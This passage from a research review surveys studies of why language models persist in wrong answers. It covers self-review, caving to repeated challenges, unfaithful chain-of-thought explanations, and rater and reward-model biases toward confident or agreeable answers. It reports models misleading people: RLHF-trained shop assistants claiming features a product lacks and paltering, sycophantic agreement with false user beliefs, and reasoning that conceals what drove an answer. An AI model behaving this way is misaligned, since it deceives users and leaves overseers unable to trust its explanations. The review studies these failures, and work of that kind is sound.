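Review worked well on the logic puzzles but fixed few errors on the exam. After review, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 12% of the exam questions it had first got wrong and on only 23% of those it had first got right, so its review was not much better than a fresh guess. The answers that "stayed wrong" mostly reflected a lack of knowledge, and the model may have replaced one wrong answer with another. The exam also used a separate critique step that the logic puzzles did not, which could explain part of the difference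 between the two results.

### Whether reasoning models do better

Gemini Pro, a reasoning model, corrected all its errors on the logic puzzles, though it had gotten only 3% of the puzzles wrong. Stav and colleagues used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam, where it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than the other models did. But its wrong answers were about as likely as theirs to stay wrong.

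The clearest gains come while a model is still reasoning. Tsui planted errors in the text of Qwen3-32B, which can run with extended reasoning on or off. The model then reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Both modes use the same weights, so the model must have had the ability to correct the errors in both. With reasoning off, adding the word "Wait" after the error raised accuracy to 79.3%. Across the 14 models without extended reasoning, adding it reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

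These models have therefore become much better at dropping a mistake before they give a final answer. There is weaker evidence that they reconsider well afterwards. Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, which also reasons before answering, was still biased towards its first answer when that answer was visible.

### Giving way under pressure

*Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* (2023) tested both models on 80 medical exam questions and followed each answer with "are you sure?" ChatGPT changed 40 of its 50 right answers and 26 of its 30 wrong ones, so whether it changed an answer had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was right. GPT-4 changed none of its answers, including the eight wrong ones. Both models could see their first answers, and OpenAI had trained both on human preferences, so neither fact alone can explain this difference.

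*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) tested more persistent questioning by challenging four systems over three rounds on 237 questions. All four changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro, for example, lost 43 right answers and corrected 10 wrong ones, but it had far more right answers to lose. Its final score implies that it lost about 21% of its right answers and corrected about 31% of its wrong ones. Across the four systems, the share of right answers lost ranged from 19% to 25%, and the share of wrong answers corrected ranged from 25% to 38%. A wrong answer was therefore slightly more likely to be corrected than a right answer was to be lost, but the systems were poor at telling justified challenges from unjustified ones.

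A user can also pressure a model by repeating a falsehood. University of Arizona researchers tested seven models in long conversations and published the results in *Scientific Reports*. According to University of Arizona News (2026), GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm false statements repeated in the conversation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics, where models are also most likely to make their own errors. Some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers called "reverberation".

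The same study found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every error when given a second chance. This is much better than the self-review results, perhaps because the models had agreed with statements they could recognise as false, whereas in an expert exam they often don't know the answer. DeepSeek-R1 was rated the most persuadable, but mainly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers. All seven models are several generations old.

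Whether a model changes its answer also depends on which model objects. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, a 2026 study, had three models debate photographs of plants. Qwen-VL changed its verdict 882 times citing GPT-4.1's reasoning, while GPT-4.1 changed its verdict 145 times because of Qwen-VL. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited it for 324 changes. When one model rarely changes its answer and another does so easily, a debate can spread the first model's error.

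These results fit together because they reflect two opposing biases. A model tends to keep an answer of its own that it can see, but an objection moves it away from that answer more than the evidence warrants. In Gemma's case the two biases partly cancelled out. With both present, its confidence was 9 points too high, compared with 21 points too high when it saw only its own answer and 30 points too low when it met only an objection. Which bias is stronger in a real conversation depends on the model, its initial confidence and how easily it can check the answer. Whether the objection is correct matters less than it should, except on tasks like the logic puzzles.

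### What is missing on the cause

Almost none of these experiments compare a base model with its preference-trained version, so they show that wrong answers persist but not why. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make models too deferential to objections, and propose testing models trained without it. Deference could explain why a model abandons its answer when challenged, but not why it favours its own answer when it can see it. Ordinary sycophancy should also make a model overreact to agreement, but Gemma hardly did.

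*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* included base models in its calibration comparison, but ran its test of "own" and user answers only on tuned models. Perez and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF, but tested sycophancy only on matters of opinion.

Tsui comes closest to identifying a cause in training. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several post-training datasets. The median example in the general-purpose datasets had none, while the medians in two large datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The test was largely mathematical but most of the examples were not, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

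Tsui attributes the blind spot to human demonstrations and preferences, which favour polished answers with no visible mistakes. The experiment only partly supports this, showing that different training examples can reduce the blind spot. The starting model had already gone through both SFT and preference training, and either could have caused the blind spot. General SFT data without corrections might be enough to cause it.

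Preference training could also make models keep wrong answers indirectly, by raising their confidence. Gemma switched answers less often when its initial confidence was higher, and DPO raised the token probabilities of Tülu 3's wrong answers. If Tülu 3 also switches less when it is more confident, DPO should have made it less likely to change those answers. Some evidence suggests that this kind of confidence drives a model's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They measured the difference in its internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference as it answered new ones. Adding it made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

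Running the two-turn test on Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR would show whether a rise in confidence also makes wrong answers harder to correct. All three versions can follow the chat format the test requires, and their weights are public.

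## Studies of the explanations given for wrong answers

In the invented botanist case, the model's answer included a street and a father in the silk trade, and such details make a wrong answer harder to reject. Suppose the user asks how the model concluded that the botanist was born in Lyon, and it replies that the parish register there records the baptism. This explanation is fluent if it reads well, and coherent if it supports the answer, as a baptism in Lyon supports a birth in Lyon. It is correct only if the register exists and contains the entry. It is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, which may just have been that botanists and Lyon often appear together in the training text.

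Researchers often combine fluency and coherence into one property. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which covers how understandable, coherent and convincing an explanation seems. A faithful explanation can still be incorrect, because a model can accurately report bad reasoning. Incorrect explanations are most likely to mislead when they are fluent and coherent, because the reader then needs outside knowledge to find the mistake.

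### Economics problems with an irrelevant passage

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) graded several of these properties separately. It tested 38 language models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Every problem had two versions, one with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. Akimitsu gave the models each version with and without a request for a complete explanation and repeated every prompt five times, producing 45,402 graded responses.

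Another model, Grok 4.3, compared the responses with the worked solutions. A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked 2,750 of the explanations and agreed with it on 97.6% of them. When the prompt requested an explanation, the results were:

| Share of responses with | No extra passage | Extra passage |
|---|---|---|
| A right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Any explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
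| An answer that follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage made the models wrong much more often but hardly changed how often they gave a coherent explanation. Akimitsu does not report coherence for wrong answers alone, but the totals imply a minimum. With the passage, 84.6% of responses were coherent and only 49.1% were right, so at least 35.5% were both coherent and wrong, which is about 70% of the wrong answers. Without the passage, the minimum is 63% of the wrong answers. Most wrong answers therefore came with reasoning that led to them, and a reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed would have accepted them. Automated judges can have similar trouble, as *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) argues.

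Requesting an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points across both versions of the problems, so explaining did not cause the errors. But the passage lowered accuracy about as much with the request as without it. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate overall, but the passage still lowered their accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 points for models with no reasoning mode. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

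Akimitsu also measured persistence under repeated sampling, using a score that equals 1 when a model gives the same final answer in all five runs. The passage lowered this score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for those with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that models without a reasoning mode tend to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models change their answers between runs.

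The evidence for this is thin. A rise of 0.017 means about one fewer change of answer in every 12 sets of five runs, and only five models had no reasoning mode. The score covers right answers as well as wrong ones. All the runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most likely next token, so one would expect repetition anyway. The wrong answers might have varied much more at the settings people normally use.

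The "more confident" in the title refers to ratings of difficulty. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, and they rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on average. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The evidence is better that the models failed to anticipate where they would go wrong. With the passage, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the quarter of problems they had rated easiest and by 6.1 on the quarter they had rated hardest. Part of that gap arises because in 42.3% of the hardest-rated cases the model had never solved the problem even without the passage, so its accuracy could not fall.

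### The same answer to opposite questions

A coherent explanation can also conceal what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with added text that pointed towards a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the models' answers shifted significantly, while their reasoning did not mention the added text. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) calls these explanations misleading rationales. Because Turpin and colleagues had added the text themselves, they knew what a faithful explanation would have to mention. But most users don't plant hints in their questions, so the experiment could not show how often explanations omit such influences in ordinary use.

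*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of opposite questions instead of hints. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No" to the first question 198 times out of 200, but it also answered "No" to the second, incorrectly, 126 times out of 200. In the paper's example, its explanation for the first answer was that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere, while its explanation for the second was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense.

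The full test had 4,834 such pairs, comparing things like the locations of towns, the lengths of books and the release dates of films. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards "Yes" or "No" by at least five percentage points. That lean also had to favour the wrong answer to the question the model got wrong more often. Every unfaithful pair therefore includes a question that the model got wrong at least half the time, after writing out reasoning for each answer.

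| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
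| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning mode | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

The base model did slightly worse than the instruction-tuned Llama model, so preference training can't be the only source of these arguments. This is one of the few comparisons of explanations before and after post-training, but the base model may have copied its style of argument from the instruction-tuned model. The base model needed examples to answer in the right format, and Arcuschin and colleagues gave it five worked answers written by the instruction-tuned model.

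A model might also contradict itself because different wording leads it to recall different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed a fact, such as a film's release date, but kept the same line of argument, which could be faulty recall. In about 18%, it changed the argument but not the facts, which faulty recall can't explain. The researchers also used Llama 3.3's internal activity before it began reasoning to predict how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" on each type of question. The best predictor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation, which suggests that the model leans towards an answer before it produces an argument.

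The lowest unfaithfulness rates in the table are hard to interpret because some of the apparent contradictions may come from unclear questions. One of the researchers checked a sample of the final question pairs and judged 2% of them ambiguous, and nine of the 16 models had unfaithfulness rates below 2%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more of these explanations when it abstained less. With a short reasoning budget, at least one of its ten responses reached no clear answer on 27.1% of the questions. With a long budget, this fell to 6.5%, while the number of unfaithful pairs rose from 2 to about 12. In some of the extra cases, the model had declined to answer for lack of information with the short budget, but made up reasons for a "Yes" or a "No" with the long one.

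These results don't mean that explanations are worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests like those of Turpin and Arcuschin look for failures that disappear as models improve. They measured how much an explanation helps an observer to predict the model's answer to a similar question:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

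Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the fraction of an observer's errors that an explanation removes. If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 75% to 80%, it removes a fifth of the errors, so NSG is 0.2. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models acted as observers, including some of the 18, such as Gemini 3 Flash. NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The models' own explanations helped observers more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

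Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In a question about a car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that explanation.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign that RLHF teaches models to hide socially unacceptable reasons, which some researchers suspect it does. When models predicted people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes to sex, race or age made no difference.

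### Explanations after the model learns the right answer

Models can also explain their errors fluently once someone has pointed them out. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models matched short texts to writers of different ages. At the end of 603 sessions, the researcher showed the model the true ages and asked what had led to its choices. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of its 114 explanations. In the passages the researcher read, it was describing its own reasoning, such as its assumption that an enthusiastic sports fan must be a teenager.

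DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six when it saw the texts without any background, at 23%, and the highest mean confidence, at 88%. Having more errors to explain than the better models doesn't account for how often it mentioned stereotypes, since GPT-4o was right 25% of the time and used such words in 2 of 114 explanations. Grok 4.5 was right 35% of the time and used them in 5 of 113. How perceptively a model explained its mistakes was therefore little indication of how often it made them.

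Once a model has the true ages, it can work backwards to a plausible reason for the error, even if that reason had nothing to do with its first answer. The study also did not give the models a new set of texts in the same conversation, so it can't show whether a good diagnosis would have improved the next attempt. It used only three texts on one topic, and it counted words in the explanations without checking what they meant in context.

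### Whether justifications become more convincing with size

No study appears to have tested directly whether models' justifications for wrong answers become more fluent as the models grow. To do so, researchers could collect wrong answers to the same questions from several sizes of one model family and have people rate the explanations without knowing which model wrote them.

The closest evidence concerns how easily other models detect the errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, both to solve problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning and to judge one another's solutions. When the solvers were more capable, the judges rejected a much smaller share of their wrong solutions but accepted only slightly more of their right ones.

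When GPT-4o screened solutions from the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and kept only those it judged correct, the gap in accuracy between the two models shrank by 75.7%. GPT-4o was better at filtering out the smaller model's mistakes than the larger model's.

Problem difficulty is unlikely to fully explain why stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Stronger models may fail only on harder problems, but the judges' rate of catching wrong solutions had no consistent relation to difficulty. Another possible explanation is that strong models share misconceptions with the models that judge them, in which case a human expert might catch errors that the judges missed. All the models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of preference training from that of general ability.

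Formal proofs show a similar change in the type of error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that weaker models made many more errors of syntax than of meaning, while the strongest, particularly Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2, made more errors of meaning than of syntax. A wrong proof from a strong model is therefore more likely to have the correct form. However, the study compared models from different companies, not different sizes of one model.

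More studies have asked whether explanations become more faithful with size, and they disagree:

| Study | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) | 75 models, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Faithfulness rose with size within each family |
| *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) | Several sizes in each family | Each doubling of size went with a gain of 11.9 points |
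| *Lie to Me* (2026) | 12 reasoning models from different families | Size explained only 7% of the variation |
| Mayne and colleagues | 18 models | Rose in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, no clear trend in proprietary models |

The gains appear mainly in comparisons within families of open models, many of them small. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability. That would fit all four results, but it would not show whether larger models' wrong answers are more persuasive, because a faithful explanation of a mistake can be as convincing as an unfaithful one.

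### Misleading answers before and after RLHF

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the reward changes how models justify their answers. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The study compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with versions trained with RLHF to maximize users' immediate satisfaction.

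The models played a shop assistant helping a customer choose among three products. The customer could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's prompt listed each product's features. The researchers varied whether the list for the cheapest product showed that it had the requested feature, showed that it did not, or left this unclear. They recorded how often the assistant presented that product as having the feature.

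| Feature, according to the prompt | Llama 3 8B, before → after RLHF | Llama 2 7B, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

When one customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, the original model wrote that the list didn't show whether the cheapest option had one. After RLHF, the model wrote that all three options had the button and recommended the cheapest. Wen and colleagues (2024) similarly found that a model invented evidence in a question-answering experiment.

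To see whether RLHF had confused the models about the facts, Liang and colleagues asked them separately whether the product had the feature and recorded the probability $p$ of a "yes". They compared it with $y$, which is 1 if the assistant had told the customer that the product had the feature and 0 if it had denied it. Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A model that claims a feature only when it gives a high probability to the feature being there scores close to 0. A model whose claims have no relation to its probabilities scores close to 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers concluded that the models had not lost track of the truth so much as stopped reporting it. Part of the rise may have a simpler cause, because a correlation tends to shrink when nearly all the claims are the same, and after RLHF most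 of them were "yes".

A second part of the study used another model, o3-mini, to look for four kinds of misleading language. In the shop, unverified claims rose by 55.6% after RLHF, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression, by 57.8%. Vague qualifiers such as "might" and "could" also rose, by 26.8%, so RLHF did not simply remove hedges. For example, one model told a customer who wanted an OLED television that two sets "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks, when the prompt did not specify their type of screen.

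Paltering also became more harmful. By the researchers' estimate, the amount by which it reduced the value of customers' purchases nearly doubled, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed. Paltering depends on leaving something out, which readers find hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), missing steps were the hardest flaw for both people and models to detect in a chain of reasoning. Over five attempts, a model checker found every contradiction every time but caught only 42% of the omissions at least once.

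The labels for misleading language are less reliable than the counts of false claims about products. Ten people judged each of 30 responses, and their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases. In a follow-up study, people agreed with the model judge more often, but only after reading its reasoning, which may have swayed them.

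The index itself also has problems. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.987 and 0.952 on a related test, so close to the maximum that the researchers could not tell whether different prompts made them worse. The correlations printed beside those scores don't match them. For GPT-4o-mini the paper gives −0.48, which would make the index 0.52. A score of 0.952 would require a correlation of −0.048.

Frankfurt's idea may also misdescribe many confident errors. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) disputes an earlier paper that applied the idea to ChatGPT, arguing that the problem is often that the relevant facts have no way to affect the model's answer. This fits the case of the botanist, whose birthplace the model may never have learned, but not the case of the shop, where the prompt listed the missing feature.

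The most important limit is that the result may not fully apply to ordinary preference training. Both models were small, and their answers before RLHF already read like those of a finished chatbot, so they had probably already been through some preference training. On two other sets of questions, one about other kinds of advice and one about politics, the same four kinds of language rose by only 4% to 10%. The prompt could have a larger effect. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to serve a company's interests as well as the user's raised its unverified claims by 26.1%.

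The shop setting was also close to a worst case for the reward. Customers could not check the features, and the training optimized for their satisfaction before they could discover that the product lacked what they had asked for.

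## What human raters and reward models reward

Paid raters, unlike the customers in the shop experiment, can often check an answer by looking up a claim or comparing a summary with its source article. But checking takes time, and if raters judge partly by tone, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score answers partly by tone too.

### How tone affects the errors raters report

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five models of that period to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain, or to use simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers with each kind of error, leaving out refusals:

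| Requested style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Prompt misstated: crowdworkers | Prompt misstated: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the authoritative answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer mistakes. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the twofold difference could be due to chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' and the researchers' error counts for authoritative answers is much too large to be due to chance.

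The crowdworkers probably missed some errors because they didn't take the time to check, not only because they lacked knowledge. The instructions told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, and they could have found misstatements of the prompt by rereading it. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

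In an earlier part of the study, one group of people rated 900 texts for overall quality and another group marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may still have cared about facts, since they couldn't penalise errors they missed. The texts also came from writing tasks, where a refusal is different from answering "I don't know" to a factual question.

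Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and quality, but could not tell which caused which. They asked raters about assertiveness and persuasiveness in a single question, and a good answer may be persuasive because it is good.

### What predicts a rater's choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined labels that a developer had actually used for training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then predicted the human choices with the formula

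$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much raters valued the feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward replaced by a weighted sum of features that people can name. It predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

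Raters favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, but also answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

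Raters can therefore value truth and still choose a wrong answer. Suppose truthfulness, agreement and an authoritative tone each add six percentage points to an answer's chance of being chosen, a weight of about 0.24. If one answer is more truthful but the other is more authoritative and closer to the user's views, the less truthful answer has a net advantage of 0.24 and wins 56% of the time.

GPT-4 judged truthfulness by reading the answers, so it would have counted a convincing false answer as truthful. The weight on "truthful" therefore partly measures how much raters favored answers that seemed truthful, and they may have rewarded actual accuracy less than the analysis suggests.

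In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared answers that convincingly agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were more persuasive than typical errors because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts with the help of a preference model.

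More recent work suggests that the taste for agreement is weaker than this, and that it varies between groups of raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far answers in three preference datasets validated what the user had said:

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
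|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this preference is harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. The datasets differed most on claims that were wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, but lost more often in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points. A developer could reduce this bias by changing who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. The study measured agreement with users, not assertive wording, so a preference for assertiveness may not vary in the same way.

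### Explanations, hedges and trust

Reward models often score an answer together with its explanation, so it matters how explanations affect people who can't judge the answer itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each participant saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

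Participants who read the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the probabilities contained information about errors that the explanations didn't convey.

The researchers then varied whether an answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and whether its explanation was long, short or missing. For GPT-3.5, the median answer length was 115 words with a long explanation, 34 with a short one and 9 with none.

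Long explanations made participants more confident in the answer than short ones did, with a Bayes factor of 25 in favor of this effect over no effect. But longer explanations didn't help participants spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

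Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". To simulate a model that hedges when it should, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's token probabilities. In this subset, participants' trust followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers were no more accurate.

It is often sensible to trust a hedged answer less, but doing so can reward overconfidence when the answer is wrong. For example, a rater might compare two answers that give the same wrong birthplace, only one of which says "probably". If the hedge makes that answer seem weaker, the rater may prefer the other, and training will then discourage justified doubt.

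Those experiments used models that are now several generations old, but newer studies have found related effects of a chatbot's manner. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that users agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warmer, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked the answers and others never did. Both studies measured trust in a chatbot, not which of two answers people would choose.

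### The same answer with different confidence scores

In human preference data, assertive answers differ from cautious ones in many ways, including length and accuracy. Reward models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give them the same answer twice and change only the confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer.

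They added an instruction to state a confidence score, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The researchers made four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected answers, no scores | Whether the reward model can tell them apart |
| Preferred answer, high score against low score | Whether it favours confidence in good answers |
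| Rejected answer, high score against low score | Whether it favours confidence in bad answers |
| Preferred answer with a low score against rejected answer with a high score | Whether confidence can outweigh quality |

Without confidence scores, the reward model ArmoRM and the DPO-trained model Tülu 2 7B usually ranked the preferred answer higher. A DPO model contains an implicit reward, so it can be tested in the same way. With scores attached, both models consistently favoured high confidence, whether the answer was preferred or rejected. In the last comparison, they ranked the rejected answer higher much more often than they had without scores. A third reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, also favoured high confidence in rejected answers.

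The comparison of rejected answers is the most informative. A reward model can be right to favour high confidence in a good answer, since a model that answers correctly but adds "Confidence: 2" is badly calibrated. A reward model that also favours high confidence in bad answers is not using the stated confidence to judge the answer. Rejected answers aren't always false, however, because an answer can also lose for being unhelpful or badly written.

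The source of the bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally contains no explicit confidence scores, so human raters can't have directly taught these models to prefer a 9 to a 2. The models may have generalised from raters' preference for assertive wording, or they may associate high numbers with quality, as in review ratings. Replacing the scores with phrases like "probably" and "I'm not certain" would make the test more similar to reward models' ordinary training data.

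### Plausible explanations and automated judges

Developers also use language models as judges, to test other models and to provide training labels. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, from October 2026, tested 14 such judges on questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether to accept the answer. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

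| Average of 14 judges | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones, so average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and most of the change would not be visible from accuracy alone.

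The study separated leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong with two standard measures:

$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(W) + z(R)\big]$$

Here $W$ is the share of wrong answers rejected, $R$ is the share of right answers rejected, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more willingness to accept. On the table's averages, a plain justification raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84.

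Ordinary, relevant reasoning in support of the answer misled the judges, and capable models produce such reasoning by default. Extra text alone didn't have this effect. Generic explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. Adding persuasive techniques to a plain justification made no difference on average.

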